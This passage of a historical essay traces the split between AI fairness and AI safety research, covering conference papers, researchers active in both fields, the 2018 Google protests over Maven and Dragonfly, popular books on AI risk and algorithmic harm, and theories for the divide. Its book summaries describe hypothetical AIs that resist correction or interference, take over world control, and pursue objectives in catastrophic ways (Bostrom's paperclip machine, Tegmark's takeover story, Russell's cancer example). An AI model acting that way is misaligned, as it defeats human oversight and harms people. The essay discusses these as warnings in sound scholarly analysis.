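| Fairness | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| Safety | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 41 | 44 | 85 |
| All papers | 57 | 69 | 126 |

Several titles are ambiguous, and a looser definition of safety could raise its total to about 15. Some papers probably discuss both subjects without mentioning them in the title. But fairness papers still far outnumber safety papers, despite the conference's safety sponsors. Most papers were about neither, covering subjects such as privacy, moral rules for robots and the regulation of self-driving cars.

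Fairness researchers published important work at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. In 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini presented a study there of what happened after researchers publicly named companies with biased products. The conference's safety papers included one by Ryan Carey on whether a machine that learns its objective from a person might still resist correction.

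Scheduling made it harder to attend all three of AIES, SafeAI and FAT* in 2019. AIES met in Honolulu on 27 and 28 January, and SafeAI met there on the 27th. FAT* opened on 29 January in Atlanta, more than 4,000 miles away.

### Researchers who worked in both areas

A small group of researchers contributed to both fields:

| Researcher | Safety | Fairness and accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Adrian Weller | Helped organise Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild and Safe ML | Chaired a FAT* track on statistics and machine learning |
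| Anca Dragan | Co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game* and helped organise Aligned Artificial Intelligence | Studied how people change their behaviour to get better scores |
| Smitha Milli | Studied the drawbacks of making robots too obedient | Worked with Dragan and Hardt on the same study of scores |
| McKane Andrus | Studied how seemingly pointless social rules could help with alignment | Worked with Thomas Krendl Gilbert on a just way to measure social qualities |
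| Zachary Lipton | Helped develop a way for machines to learn to avoid catastrophic mistakes | Reviewed papers for FAT* |

Most of them worked on mathematical methods, which they could take from one subject to the other. Andrus and Gilbert were more interested in how researchers framed social problems. Andrus also presented a student abstract, "On Serving Two Masters", at AIES in 2019, about using critical social thought to guide work on AI that is compatible with human interests.

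Dragan, Milli, Andrus and Gilbert all had ties to Berkeley, so their joint projects probably came more from daily contact there than from meeting at an annual conference.

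## The technology worker protests of 2018

At conferences, fairness and safety researchers mostly discussed how to design AI. In 2018, thousands of employees at Google and other companies protested over who was buying it and pressed their employers to drop work for armies and immigration authorities. Fairness researchers joined these protests and helped lead some. Safety researchers put more effort into seeking a ban on autonomous weapons and advising companies, though some also supported the protesters.

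### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to use software to identify people and objects in drone footage. Google won part of the work that September through another contractor, which helped keep Google's role quiet. Kowitt (2019) reports in *Inside Google's Civil War* that several senior engineers objected privately before most of their colleagues had heard of the project. Then an employee wrote about it on Google's internal social network, and in March 2018 journalists made Google's role public.

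Google's managers called the Maven technology defensive and held three meetings on the ethics of AI. At a company meeting in March, a woman who had left the Defense Department to avoid working on military technology asked how she could tell management that this was not okay. Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, answered that being able to ask the question there already gave her a powerful voice. The protest organisers disagreed and made sure somebody asked about Maven every week.

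In April the *New York Times* reported that more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Shane and Wakabayashi, *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, 2018). The number of signatures eventually reached nearly 5,000. The employees wanted Google to cancel the contract and promise that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology" (Fortune, 2018). They warned that Maven could damage Google's brand and its "ability to compete for talent" (Hsu, *Google Decides Not to Renew a Military AI Contract*). About a dozen people resigned.

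On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told her staff that Google would not renew the Maven contract when it ended in March 2019. Executives had played it down as a $9 million deal, but The Intercept (2018) found that they had expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. On 7 June Pichai published Google's AI Principles, which Greene had promised employees in April. Google ruled out AI for weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and technology whose purpose conflicts with human rights law. It would still work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

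Pichai later played down the protest. He said, "We don't run the company by referendum," and that he had listened to the people actually building AI. If so, employees still influenced the decision, but the AI specialists had the most influence.

### Dragonfly and the walkout

In August The Intercept revealed that Google was working on Dragonfly, a search engine for China that would hide results about subjects such as human rights and democracy. Some employees learned only then that their work was part of it. More than 1,400 employees signed a letter, which BuzzFeed News published in full in *Google Employees Are Organizing To Protest The Company’s Secret, Censored Search Engine*.

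The employees wanted Google to end Dragonfly, include ordinary staff in ethical reviews, and give each person enough information to decide what to work on. In a covering email, two employees called fighting one project at a time "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Google had continued Dragonfly after publishing its AI Principles, and the employees took this as proof that principles alone were not enough.

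The walkout on 1 November was about sexual harassment. The *New York Times* had reported that Google gave a former executive a $90 million exit package despite a misconduct accusation that the company considered credible. The executive disputed the report. By the organisers' count, about 20,000 people in 50 cities walked out. Most of their five demands, listed by 9to5Google, concerned harassment and pay, but they also wanted an employee on Google's board.

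| Date | Protest | Main demands | What Google did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Letter about Maven | Cancel the contract and never build warfare technology | Let the contract run out and ruled out AI for weapons, but kept other military work |
| August 2018 | Letter about Dragonfly | Ethical reviews that include ordinary staff, and openness about projects | Ended Dragonfly by December |
| November 2018 | Walkout | End forced arbitration, report on harassment, put an employee on the board | Ended forced arbitration, which had kept disputes with staff out of court |
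| April 2019 | Letter about Google's AI advisory council | Remove the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank | Disbanded the whole council |

Google was more willing to drop a project than to give employees a say in choosing the next one. It refused to grant the board seat and said its internal ethics boards already assessed new projects well, according to VentureBeat.

### Letters at other companies

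The result on Maven encouraged employees at other companies. In June 2018, after the US government separated migrant children from their parents at the Mexican border, staff at Microsoft and Salesforce asked their employers to stop supplying the immigration and border agencies. The Salesforce letter had more than 650 signatures. Microsoft employees also objected to a contract to supply the US Army with augmented-reality headsets.

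Amazon employees demanded that the company stop selling face recognition to the government. The Internet Health Report describes the software as racially biased, but a more accurate version would not have met this demand. The employees' position was closer to that of audience members at FAT* 2018 who couldn't celebrate better face analysis because it also improved surveillance.

These campaigns produced fewer clear results. In 2020, Belfield still listed the immigration contracts as matters of debate and did not count them among the clear successes.

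### What fairness researchers did

Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now, also led a research group at Google. She took part in the campaigns against Maven and Dragonfly and helped organise the walkout. She told Kowitt that she saw few other structures "that are checking tech power".

AI Now's 2018 report, which she co-wrote, drew on some of this experience to recommend that companies protect whistleblowers, employees who organise, and conscientious objectors (people who refuse particular work on moral grounds). With such protection, an engineer could have declined to help with Maven and kept her job. Laura Nolan, a Google engineer in Ireland, quit rather than do work that would have supported later stages of the project.

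Academics supported the Maven protesters with a letter of their own in May 2018. Lucy Suchman, Lilly Irani and Peter Asaro wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), and Kate Crawford and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed it. ICRAC's *Researchers in Support of Google Employees* lists 1,179 signatures as of 25 June. Suchman already had a connection to the fairness community, having spoken at the first AI Now symposium, and Asaro had one to the safety community, having received one of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 safety grants.

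Suchman and her co-authors combined arguments that the two communities usually made separately. They objected that drone strikes relied on biased judgements, such as treating all adult men in an area as militants, and that more accurate image analysis could not correct these judgements. They also feared that commanders who came to trust the software would stop checking it, and that drones would eventually kill without "meaningful human control", a phrase that DeepMind's ethics and safety teams had both used.

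The dispute over Google's advisory council had worse consequences for Whittaker. In April 2019 she and another organiser of the walkout, Claire Stapleton, accused Google of retaliating against them. Whittaker wrote that after the council ended, Google told her to give up her work on AI ethics, including at AI Now, if she wanted to stay. Google denied retaliating. The two women led a meeting that about 10,000 employees watched live or on video, according to Fortune (2019), and staff held a sit-in on 1 May.

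### Where the safety community stood

The Future of Life Institute began campaigning about weapons before Google's employees did. In July 2015 it published an open letter on weapons that select and kill targets by themselves, which about 4,500 AI and robotics researchers eventually signed. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over its work with an arms company, and KAIST soon clarified that it would not develop such weapons. In July 2018 the institute published a pledge not to help build or use lethal autonomous weapons.

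The Future of Life Institute also took the employees' side over Maven. Its *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google’s Involvement With Military* summarises the academics' demands and invites readers to add their names.

Stuart Russell, who had founded Berkeley's safety centre, took a narrower position. He told Hsu that he did not oppose all military AI, and that reconnaissance, logistics and missile defence could be ethical uses. He argued that a treaty against autonomous weapons would let Google's researchers do defence work "without worrying that the AI would be used to kill people". But such a treaty would still allow a person to order a strike based on what the software had found. Suchman's main worry about Maven was that it would add to "profiling and guilt by association" in the drone programme, which can happen even when a human makes every decision.

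The AI governance programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute mostly studied the longer term. *Governing AI* (Creighton 2018), a profile of the programme published that August, describes its work with politicians, corporate leaders and engineers. It does not mention the protests, but that doesn't show the programme was indifferent to them. Jade Leung, a researcher there, told Creighton that the programme did not yet have firm enough near-term recommendations on any subject. She had also discussed the Google letter in public, when an audience at an effective altruism conference asked about it. Leung said she had been "pretty skeptical" that technical researchers could change a company's strategy, and was unsure how much hope to draw from so few cases.

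OpenAI's policy staff took the protests seriously. Miles Brundage told BuzzFeed News that if employees kept learning about government contracts from leaks, they would eventually demand transparency in general, much as the signers of the Dragonfly letter did. In a February 2019 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, Jack Clark called it very significant that people who worked on AI had realised it was political. Belfield, who worked at Cambridge's existential risk centre, later described the walkout as a success.

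### Belfield's explanation

Belfield's article describes the weapons letters, the Puerto Rico conference, the founding of FAT/ML and the Google protests as activism by a single "AI community". He attributes the community's successes partly to its members' shared culture and partly to their bargaining power.

AI specialists had bargaining power because they were scarce and hard to replace. Estimates of their number worldwide ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, and those with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. They also seemed unusually willing to leave. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had quit a job over products they thought harmful, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

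Belfield treats military AI work as needing the agreement of the government, the companies' managers and their employees. He suspects that the government and the managers had assumed they could settle the matter between themselves. Maven fits this account well. In their letter, the employees warned Google that the project could hurt recruitment, and during the campaign a few of them went on "interview strikes", refusing to help with hiring.

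The scarcity of AI specialists explains less about the walkout. The 20,000 people who walked out would have been most of the world's AI specialists by the lowest estimates, so many of them must have done other work. Kowitt found that site reliability engineers, who keep Google's services running, led much of the organising. They had a different kind of leverage, which Belfield also mentions, because an internet company needs constant maintenance and depends on public goodwill. Scarcity also does not guarantee success, since Microsoft and Amazon needed AI specialists too.

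Belfield thought most of these advantages were likely to last. Universities were training more specialists, but that would weaken employees only if supply grew faster than demand, which he considered uncertain. Employees also had some lasting disadvantages, since few technology workers belonged to unions and many companies used agreements that limited what people could say publicly, even after they left.

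Belfield sees a single community partly because he defines it broadly. He includes researchers, campaigners and some technology workers more generally, and he counts everything from private talks with executives to strikes as activism. People from the fairness and safety communities did unite over weapons. But his definition also groups an engineer who refused to interview job candidates with a researcher who advised the same company's managers, although the two could disagree completely about how to influence it.

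### Public pressure or influence from within?

The order of events over Maven is the best argument for public pressure. Senior engineers objected in private, and Google went ahead. Thousands of employees then objected together, some of them in the newspapers, and Google gave up a contract it had expected to become very valuable. Managers can replace one engineer who refuses much more easily than several thousand.

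One objection to the protests is that a competitor may do the work instead. Microsoft said it would continue selling to the military, so the protesters could keep Google out of a project without stopping it. Leaks also gave managers a reason to tell employees less. In August 2018, someone leaked remarks from a company meeting to a reporter while the meeting was still going on, and one engineer predicted that nobody would say anything interesting there again.

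Google later removed the limits on weapons and surveillance from its principles, according to the workers' campaign No Tech for Apartheid. In April 2026 employees wrote to Pichai again, this time asking him to refuse classified military work. Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026) reports that the signers included staff at DeepMind.

Leung argued for working with companies. She said that laboratories understand new AI sooner than governments do and operate across borders, while laws quickly go out of date. Companies also have selfish reasons to set good rules early, because badly designed regulation could cost them more. She gave the example of firms that make DNA to order, which began screening customers for dangerous requests a couple of years before the US government adopted the practice as policy. Clark extended the argument to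 armies, which he expected to build autonomous drones eventually. He thought they might ignore safety advice from researchers who had always treated them as an enemy.

Employees who object from inside a company have influence only while managers choose to listen. Jack Poulson, a scientist who resigned over Dragonfly, said Google told him he could come back if he did nothing "as unforgivable as speak to the press". Employees also may not know what there is to object to. Some found out only later that they had worked on Dragonfly.

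Leung accepted that companies could not govern AI alone, and that outside groups would have to check whether companies kept their promises. Although she was sceptical about the Google letter, her argument also depended on protest. She expected companies to respect public values because they would otherwise lose users and staff, and cited the recent backlashes at Google, Amazon and Microsoft as examples.

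## Popular books on algorithmic harm and AI risk

People in and around both communities also wrote for the general public. Three well-known books from 2014 to 2019 warned about machines far more capable than people, and five described the harm that algorithms were already doing. Each group of writers said little about the other's main subject, but the same newspapers reviewed both kinds of book, and a few critics read them side by side.

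### Three books on advanced AI

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014, five months before the first FAT/ML workshop. Bostrom argued that once machines reached human-level intelligence, a far more capable one would probably follow quickly and be very hard to control. His best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It uses up the world's resources to make them and stops anyone who tries to interfere. Bostrom wanted researchers to work out how to control a superintelligent machine before anyone built one. He dedicated the book to a sparrow in a fable, the only one to ask how the sparrows will tame the owl they want to raise as a servant.

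Bostrom said he wrote for an earlier version of himself, and reviewers found the book difficult to read. He warned in the preface that many of its points were "probably wrong". *The Singularity Prophets*, a hostile 2020 essay in Current Affairs about all three books, treats such warnings as a way to avoid criticism. But an author who forecasts something unprecedented should admit uncertainty, and critics can still attack the main argument.

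Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, wanted a much wider audience for *Life 3.0* (2017). The title refers to life that can redesign its own body and mind. Tegmark begins with a story about a secret team whose AI gradually takes economic and political control of the world. He wanted more safety research and a public discussion of what kind of future people would choose. In the critical essay *Prometheus Wired*, Impett connects this outlook to Tegmark's earlier book on physics, which argued that matter and life are purely mathematical. Impett cites the computer scientist Alan Blackwell's point that one can bring people and computers closer together either by making machines more like people or by making people more like machines.

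Russell (2019) wrote *Human Compatible* for general readers but also hoped to persuade AI specialists to rethink their basic assumptions. In one example, people ask a machine to cure cancer as fast as possible. Within hours it has read all the medical research and identified millions of possible drugs. It then gives everyone tumours so it can test the drugs on the whole population, which is the quickest way to find one that works. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from human behaviour, the idea behind *The Off-Switch Game*.

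### Five books on algorithms in use

The law professor Frank Pasquale argued in *The Black Box Society* (2015) that companies were learning more and more about people while hiding their own methods. Credit scoring is one of his main examples, since the results affect borrowers who can't inspect the formula. He wrote for citizens and policymakers, and wanted regulators to be able to examine such systems and limit how companies used personal data.

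Cathy O'Neil was planning a book when she spoke at the first FAT/ML workshop. In the comments on her mathbabe post about the workshop, one reader asked for examples of innocent people wronged by algorithms. Another recommended Pasquale's book, and O'Neil agreed it was "a great book".

O'Neil supplied more examples in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), which she wrote for readers without mathematical training. In one, the Washington, D.C., school district dismissed Sarah Wysocki, a teacher whose principal and pupils' parents thought highly of her, because of a score that a formula had calculated from her pupils' test results. O'Neil worried most about models that were secret, unregulated, hard to challenge and used on large numbers of people. Such models can also make their own predictions come true. If a lender refuses a student a loan because of a poor postcode, the student may miss the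 education that would have raised their income. O'Neil proposed audits, stronger laws and an ethical oath for data scientists.

In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks compared modern welfare software to nineteenth-century poorhouses. Her leading example was Indiana, which tried to privatise and automate its welfare decisions. Refusals rose by 54% compared with the previous three years. Eubanks also wrote about the child-protection software in Allegheny County that Chouldechova and her colleagues had studied. She talked to families, and objected that the software relied on records of people who used public services, so it had more data on poor parents than on rich ones. She suggested asking whether a system gives poor people more control over their lives, and whether anyone would tolerate its use on people who weren't poor.

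Safiya Umoja Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) began with a Google search for "black girls" that returned pornography. Noble, who wrote partly for librarians and other information specialists, argued that people wrongly treat an advertising company's search results as neutral. She wanted regulation and a publicly funded alternative.

The sociologist Ruha Benjamin wrote *Race After Technology* (2019) for students and activists as well as scholars. Her phrase "the New Jim Code" refers to technology that reproduces racial inequality while appearing more objective than the people it replaces. In one of her examples, software judging an international beauty contest chose almost only white winners. Benjamin was also interested in technology that people could use against this inequality, such as an app that puts users' spare change towards bail.

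### What Russell and Tegmark wrote about bias and jobs

Russell discusses algorithmic bias for about two pages, less than 1% of the main text, and employment for about eleven. Both subjects are in a chapter on the misuse of AI, which also covers surveillance and autonomous weapons.

The two pages are accurate but mostly repeat points fairness researchers had already made, for example, that a postcode can stand in for race and that several definitions of fairness can't all hold at once. Russell adds that enforcing these definitions makes predictions less accurate and loans less profitable. He calls this "perhaps disappointing" but thinks it at least makes the trade-offs clear.

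Russell knew the fairness community's mathematical work and cites papers by Moritz Hardt, Matt Kusner, Jon Kleinberg and their colleagues. But the chapter doesn't draw on the community's best-known books about the people affected. None of the five authors on algorithmic harm is in the index or the chapter's notes, although the notes recommend two recent books on surveillance.

Russell comes closest to those books when he writes about dignity. When officials let a program decide who gets parole, he writes, they show that they don't think each prisoner's circumstances are worth considering, even if the decision is really theirs. He fears a division between an elite served by people and a "vast underclass served, and controlled, by machines". Eubanks thought something like this was already happening in American welfare offices.

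Russell expected many people to end up in jobs that depend on understanding others. He thought science knew too little about happiness and fulfilment to train them well for this, and that changing education and research would take decades. He also described a warehouse worker who has algorithms directing her movements until machines replace her. His main concern was what people would do once machines could do most other jobs, while AI Now's researchers were more concerned with what employers were already doing to workers.

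Russell also used present problems to explain how more capable machines with the wrong objective could do much greater damage in the future. Google's photo app had labelled Black people as gorillas, and Russell suspected that its objective treated every mistake as equally bad, when this one is far worse than confusing two breeds of terrier. Another example was a social media program whose objective is to get as many clicks as possible. The program can show people what they like, but it can also change them so that their clicks become easier to predict. People with extreme political views are more predictable, so the program may make users more extreme without anyone intending it.

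Scott Alexander's review on his blog Slate Star Codex described Russell's approach as a very effective way to make AI safety sound normal, because readers already believe that AI is causing trouble and Russell only has to add that future AI could cause more. Alexander admired the result but feared that safety researchers would lose credibility if they joined in every panic about AI. He cited a study in which people who used social media were no more likely to back right-wing populists.

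Alexander also thought that bias received too much attention. He argued that the most popular examples only show that software can't satisfy several conflicting definitions of fairness at once, which people can't do either. This describes the mathematical dispute over COMPAS reasonably well, but not Indiana's welfare system, Wysocki's dismissal or Noble's search results, where the complaint wasn't about a choice between definitions. Alexander said he had never seen proof that algorithms were generally more biased than people, but O'Neil's argument doesn't depend on their being more biased. A flawed program can do more harm than a prejudiced manager at one company because it can reject the same applicants at every company that buys it.

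Tegmark also wrote more about work than about bias. He advised children to choose careers that would be hard to automate, such as those that require creativity or dealing with people. He imagined robot judges that would treat everyone equally, then asked whether a program that linked reoffending to race would itself be racist. He mentioned evidence that American risk-assessment software was biased against African Americans.

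Current Affairs complains that neither Bostrom nor Tegmark dealt with technology's long history of harming people because of their race or sex. Tegmark did address bias briefly in his remarks on courts. In another passage, he suggested that brain scans could make trials faster and fairer, but worried about privacy. Current Affairs asks whose brains the courts would scan, which Tegmark did not discuss. He did discuss slavery at some length, but to argue that people might one day make similar excuses for mistreating conscious machines.

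### Superintelligence in the books on harm

None of the five books on harm discusses the loss of control over advanced AI at any length. Their arguments don't depend on it, because the systems they describe are dangerous without being very intelligent. For example, a simple formula can ruin a teacher's career if nobody checks it and she can't appeal.

They still shared one worry with Russell, that people were handing too many decisions to machines. Noble wanted to know who loses power when an institution depends on a machine. She observed that Americans began to trust computers with social decisions just as women and people of colour were gaining some power to make them, and did not think this was a coincidence. Russell asked whether anyone would still understand the machine well enough to take over, and his examples involve no discrimination. Airlines, for instance, rely on software to assign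 crews and reroute planes, and in April 2018 a single computer fault delayed or cancelled 15,000 flights in Europe.

### Reception

| Book | Sales and prizes | Notable readers and reviews |
|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | 17th on the *New York Times* list of best-selling science books, August 2014 | Bill Gates recommended it; Sam Altman called it the best thing he had read on AI risk |
| *The Black Box Society* | | O'Neil praised it |
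| *Weapons of Math Destruction* | *New York Times* bestseller; National Book Award longlist, 2016; Euler Book Prize for mathematics, 2019 | Clay Shirky praised its account of the problem but found the solutions weaker |
| *Life 3.0* | Bestseller | Barack Obama put it on his reading list for 2018 |
| *Automating Inequality* | Stephan Russo Book Prize shortlist | |
| *Algorithms of Oppression* | | Current Affairs called it incisive |
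| *Human Compatible* | Longlist for the *Financial Times* and McKinsey business book award, 2019 | *The Guardian* called it the year's most important book on AI |
| *Race After Technology* | Brooklyn Public Library's nonfiction prize, 2020 | |

Some readers of *Superintelligence* could act on its warning. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended the book and said AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Five months later he promised his $10 million for safety research, though he credited the researchers' open letter for the decision. Musk and Altman, who both admired the book, later responded to its warning by founding OpenAI, a laboratory to build advanced AI.

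Politicians were interested too. Bostrom and Tegmark both spoke at the United Nations. Hillary Clinton wrote in her 2017 memoir that she had grown more and more alarmed about AI, which she attributed to visits to Silicon Valley rather than to a book. She also wrote that her staff dreaded her bringing up "the rise of the robots" at a campaign event in Iowa.

Press interest had disadvantages. *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, a *Physics Today* review of *Human Compatible*, retells Russell's story of a meeting where he guessed that superintelligence might arrive within his children's lifetime. He had said this was strictly off the record, but less than two hours later the *Daily Telegraph* published his remarks with pictures of Terminator robots.

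The books on harm won recognition from several professions, including mathematicians and librarians. Prizes and endorsements don't show whether a book changed a law or a product, though. The effect of Noble's book would be hard to separate from the effects of her earlier articles and other people's complaints to Google.

### Did the books have separate readers?

Reviews suggest that people who read one kind of book also came across the other. The *New York Times* reviewed O'Neil's book and published an essay about Russell's. Kirkus, a magazine that booksellers and librarians use to choose stock, praised both. David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in London, reviewed *Human Compatible* for *Nature*. He doubted that superintelligence would ever arrive. He also struggled to see any intelligence in the machine from another of Russell's examples, which suffocates humanity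 while making the oceans less acidic.

Current Affairs compares the two kinds of book most directly, contrasting Noble with Bostrom, Tegmark and Russell. The essay treats Bostrom's paperclip machine as a description of capitalism, in which companies pursue profit even when it damages the planet. It also argues that technology executives criticized for real harms had an interest in presenting the machine as everyone's enemy. Its main evidence is that talk of superintelligence grew as machine learning spread. That timing also fits a simpler explanation, that people worried more about advanced AI because AI was advancing quickly.

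Alexander and the Current Affairs essayist each knew both subjects and thought the other side's subject got too much attention. Reading about both dangers evidently didn't make people weigh them equally. But two critics can't represent the public, and bestseller lists don't show how many people bought both O'Neil's book and Tegmark's.

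## Competing explanations for the separation

Fairness and safety researchers had some of the same readers, worked for some of the same companies and occasionally spoke at the same events, but they rarely wrote papers together. People have offered six explanations, and we would expect different evidence in the record for each.

| Explanation | What the record should show if it is right |
|---|---|
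| They studied different problems, on different time horizons | Joint work on the technical subjects they shared |
| They came from different disciplines, with different standards of proof | Joint work between people with similar training |
| They had separate funders and institutions | More mixing in bodies that paid for or housed both |
| They belonged to separate social networks, which differed in gender, race and politics | Joint work mainly between people who already knew each other |
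| Each dismissed the other's concerns | Hostility first, separate institutions afterwards |
| There were never two clear camps | Many people who fitted into both groups or neither |

### Different problems and time horizons

The simplest explanation is that the two groups were interested in different things. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) calls them "presentists", who want people to pay attention to existing AI, and "futurists", who care more about AI that could transform the world. Baum traces many futurists' priorities to the principle that all lives, present and future, count equally. On this view, because future people may vastly outnumber people alive today, even an unlikely threat to humanity's survival outweighs almost any present problem.

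With eight billion people alive, a research project that lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. If another 800 billion people will live in the future as long as humanity survives, the average rises to 808,000. Someone who reasons this way would probably choose that project over one that spares 10,000 people an unjust prison sentence. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off might choose the prison project, even if they accept the numbers. Baum finds it ironic that a belief in equality leads some people to fight racial bias and others to ignore it.

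*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes a similar difference in values, but also a disagreement about facts. Safety researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build AI they can't control, while fairness researchers think this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Anyone who thinks the danger is negligible will see money spent on it as wasted, and may start to doubt the motives of the people asking for funding.

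These differences explain why a MIRI mathematician and an employment lawyer had little to write about together. They explain less where the two communities' subjects overlapped. Both worked on interpretability, changing data and badly chosen objectives between 2014 and 2019, but joint papers were still rare. One defence is that people working on the same subject can have different tasks, since a defendant and an engineer need different explanations of the same model. Most people who study the same subject also never write together, so a fair test would check whether two interpretability researchers from the same community were more likely to collaborate than two from different communities.

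The difference in time horizons is also less clear than it looks. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue that people who use the terms "near-term" and "long-term" often mix up four questions: how advanced the AI is, how far in the future its effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. They used the first two questions to compare the work of several research groups, including their own at Oxford and Cambridge.

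| Group | AI systems it studied | Effects it studied |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now | Present | Near-term |
| Centre for the Governance of AI, Oxford | Present to very advanced | Mostly long-term |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | A wide range | A wide range |
| Prunkl and Whittlestone | Present and somewhat more advanced | Medium-term and long-term |

AI Now and the Oxford centre could both have studied, for example, whether biased lending software will make inequality permanent, since that question concerns a system already in use and an effect that could last for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected such questions, partly because the questions didn't fit either label. If so, dividing the field in two was keeping people away from problems that both communities had reason to study.

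Baum cites research on a similar split in nanotechnology, where most researchers wanted attention and money to go to existing work instead of technology that might transform the world much later. That dispute involved neither fairness researchers nor MIRI, so a difference in time horizons may be enough to divide a field. But the nanotechnology researchers were also competing for money, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

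### Different disciplines and standards of proof

Bristow and colleagues trace fairness research to work on biased algorithms, critical theory and the social study of science. They trace alignment to mid-twentieth-century problems of control theory, the mathematics of keeping a machine's behaviour within set limits. People trained in these traditions learn to trust different kinds of evidence. A sociologist who has spent months in a welfare office may distrust a formula that leaves out what she saw there, and a mathematician may not count her observations as a result.

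Bo and colleagues found signs of this in 2026, when they surveyed 93 researchers on AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Technical researchers tended to place less value than the others on research that collects data directly from people, through interviews, experiments or fieldwork. They also collaborated less often across disciplines. However, some technical researchers criticised their field's reliance on numbers, and one interviewee complained that people have an "obsession with a single metric".

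The survey is limited as evidence about the split for two reasons. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference for people interested in both safety and ethics, who were probably more open to other disciplines than most. They also grouped respondents by type of research, so a computer scientist who measured bias and one who worked on alignment could both count as technical.

If differences in training kept the communities apart, computer scientists in the two fields should have found it easy to work together. Most people who contributed to both fields before 2020 worked on mathematical methods, which partly supports this explanation. But the fairness community worked across much larger differences in training. Selbst, boyd and their co-authors had to agree on what a court, a programmer and a social scientist each mean by "fair". Fairness researcher Moritz Hardt and an alignment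 researcher would have had far less to explain to each other.

Differences in training can make collaboration harder. FAT* offered tutorials and a prize for interdisciplinary work, but some of its more mathematical researchers still left to start their own symposium. However, these differences can't explain why people with nearly the same training so rarely collaborated.

### Separate funders and institutions

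Roytburg and Miller attribute the separation to "institutional geography", meaning separate conferences, funding and university departments. A student in either community could find a supervisor, a grant and an audience without needing the other. Funders also influenced what people studied. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant call, for example, gave applicants little reason to propose work on discrimination. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) counts financial interests and competition as contributing causes but calls it simplistic to blame them alone.

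Large grants can't have started the separation. Fairness researchers met in Montreal in December 2014 and safety researchers met in Puerto Rico a month later, but the Future of Life Institute didn't announce its grants until July 2015. The main fund for fairness research came two years after that. The money could still have made the separation harder to undo by paying for more staff and meetings on each side.

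Several institutions tried to cover both fairness and safety, but most showed little mixing between the two. None of the 126 paper titles from the first two AI, Ethics, and Society conferences covers both. The Partnership on AI assigned them to different working groups, and Google and DeepMind assigned them to different teams. Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre studied both, but only one of its well-known researchers, Adrian Weller, also helped run FAT*. Reid Hoffman funded both communities, but through separate organisations.

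Fairness and safety researchers who shared a sponsor or an employer could still have no reason to work together, because these organizations had mostly reproduced the division internally. Their separation is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears against the idea that venues and money caused the split. Berkeley is a better test because Anca Dragan, Smitha Milli and Hardt had regular contact there. They did write papers together, which supports the idea, but one department is very little evidence.

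Roytburg and Miller propose that conferences create tracks and workshops that require technical researchers and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both sides. If organisers tried this and people kept collaborating afterwards, it would suggest that institutions had contributed heavily to the separation.

### Separate social networks

People tend to hire, invite and write with people they know. Safety researchers often met through web forums, effective altruism and private retreats, and some shared houses. Many fairness researchers met through universities, civil rights work or groups such as Women in Machine Learning and Black in AI.

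Fairness researchers have often also pointed to who belonged to these networks. Bristow and colleagues summarise the complaint that safety researchers were mostly highly educated white men from fairly affluent, secular backgrounds, and so overlooked harms that fall mainly on minorities. Some critics argue that such people expect to suffer only one kind of AI harm themselves, a disaster that threatens everybody. Kate Crawford suggested much the same in 2016.

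The attendance lists fit the idea of separate networks, since only Ryan Calo and Weller appear on both the Asilomar and 2018 FAT* lists. The joint papers from Berkeley fit it too. But people also make friends at work, so separate networks could be a result of the separation as well as a cause. Telling the difference would require evidence of whether friendships influenced which community people joined or formed afterward.

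There is less evidence about race, gender and politics. Most people who described their politics in the small FAccT survey were liberal, but comparing the two communities would require a similar survey of safety researchers from the same period. Bristow and colleagues point out that some people on the left, on the right and in many demographic groups take the danger of uncontrollable AI seriously, while others in the same groups don't. Someone's background may therefore make one danger feel more urgent without determining which community they join. The few examples of people who worked in both communities can't settle this.

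### Mutual dismissal

Baum described the debate between presentists and futurists as "sometimes bitter". If bitterness caused the separation, it should have come first.

| Year | Separate institutions and meetings | Public criticism |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Governing Algorithms; Data & Society; MIRI's new name and research plan | |
| 2014 | Future of Life Institute; first FAT/ML workshop | |
| 2015 | Puerto Rico conference; OpenAI | Andrew Ng compares fear of advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars |
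| 2016 | Berkeley's safety centre; first AI Now symposium | Crawford calls fear of superintelligence a distraction; Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, argues that AI more than 25 years away isn't worth attention; Crawford and Calo criticise the focus on AI's future |

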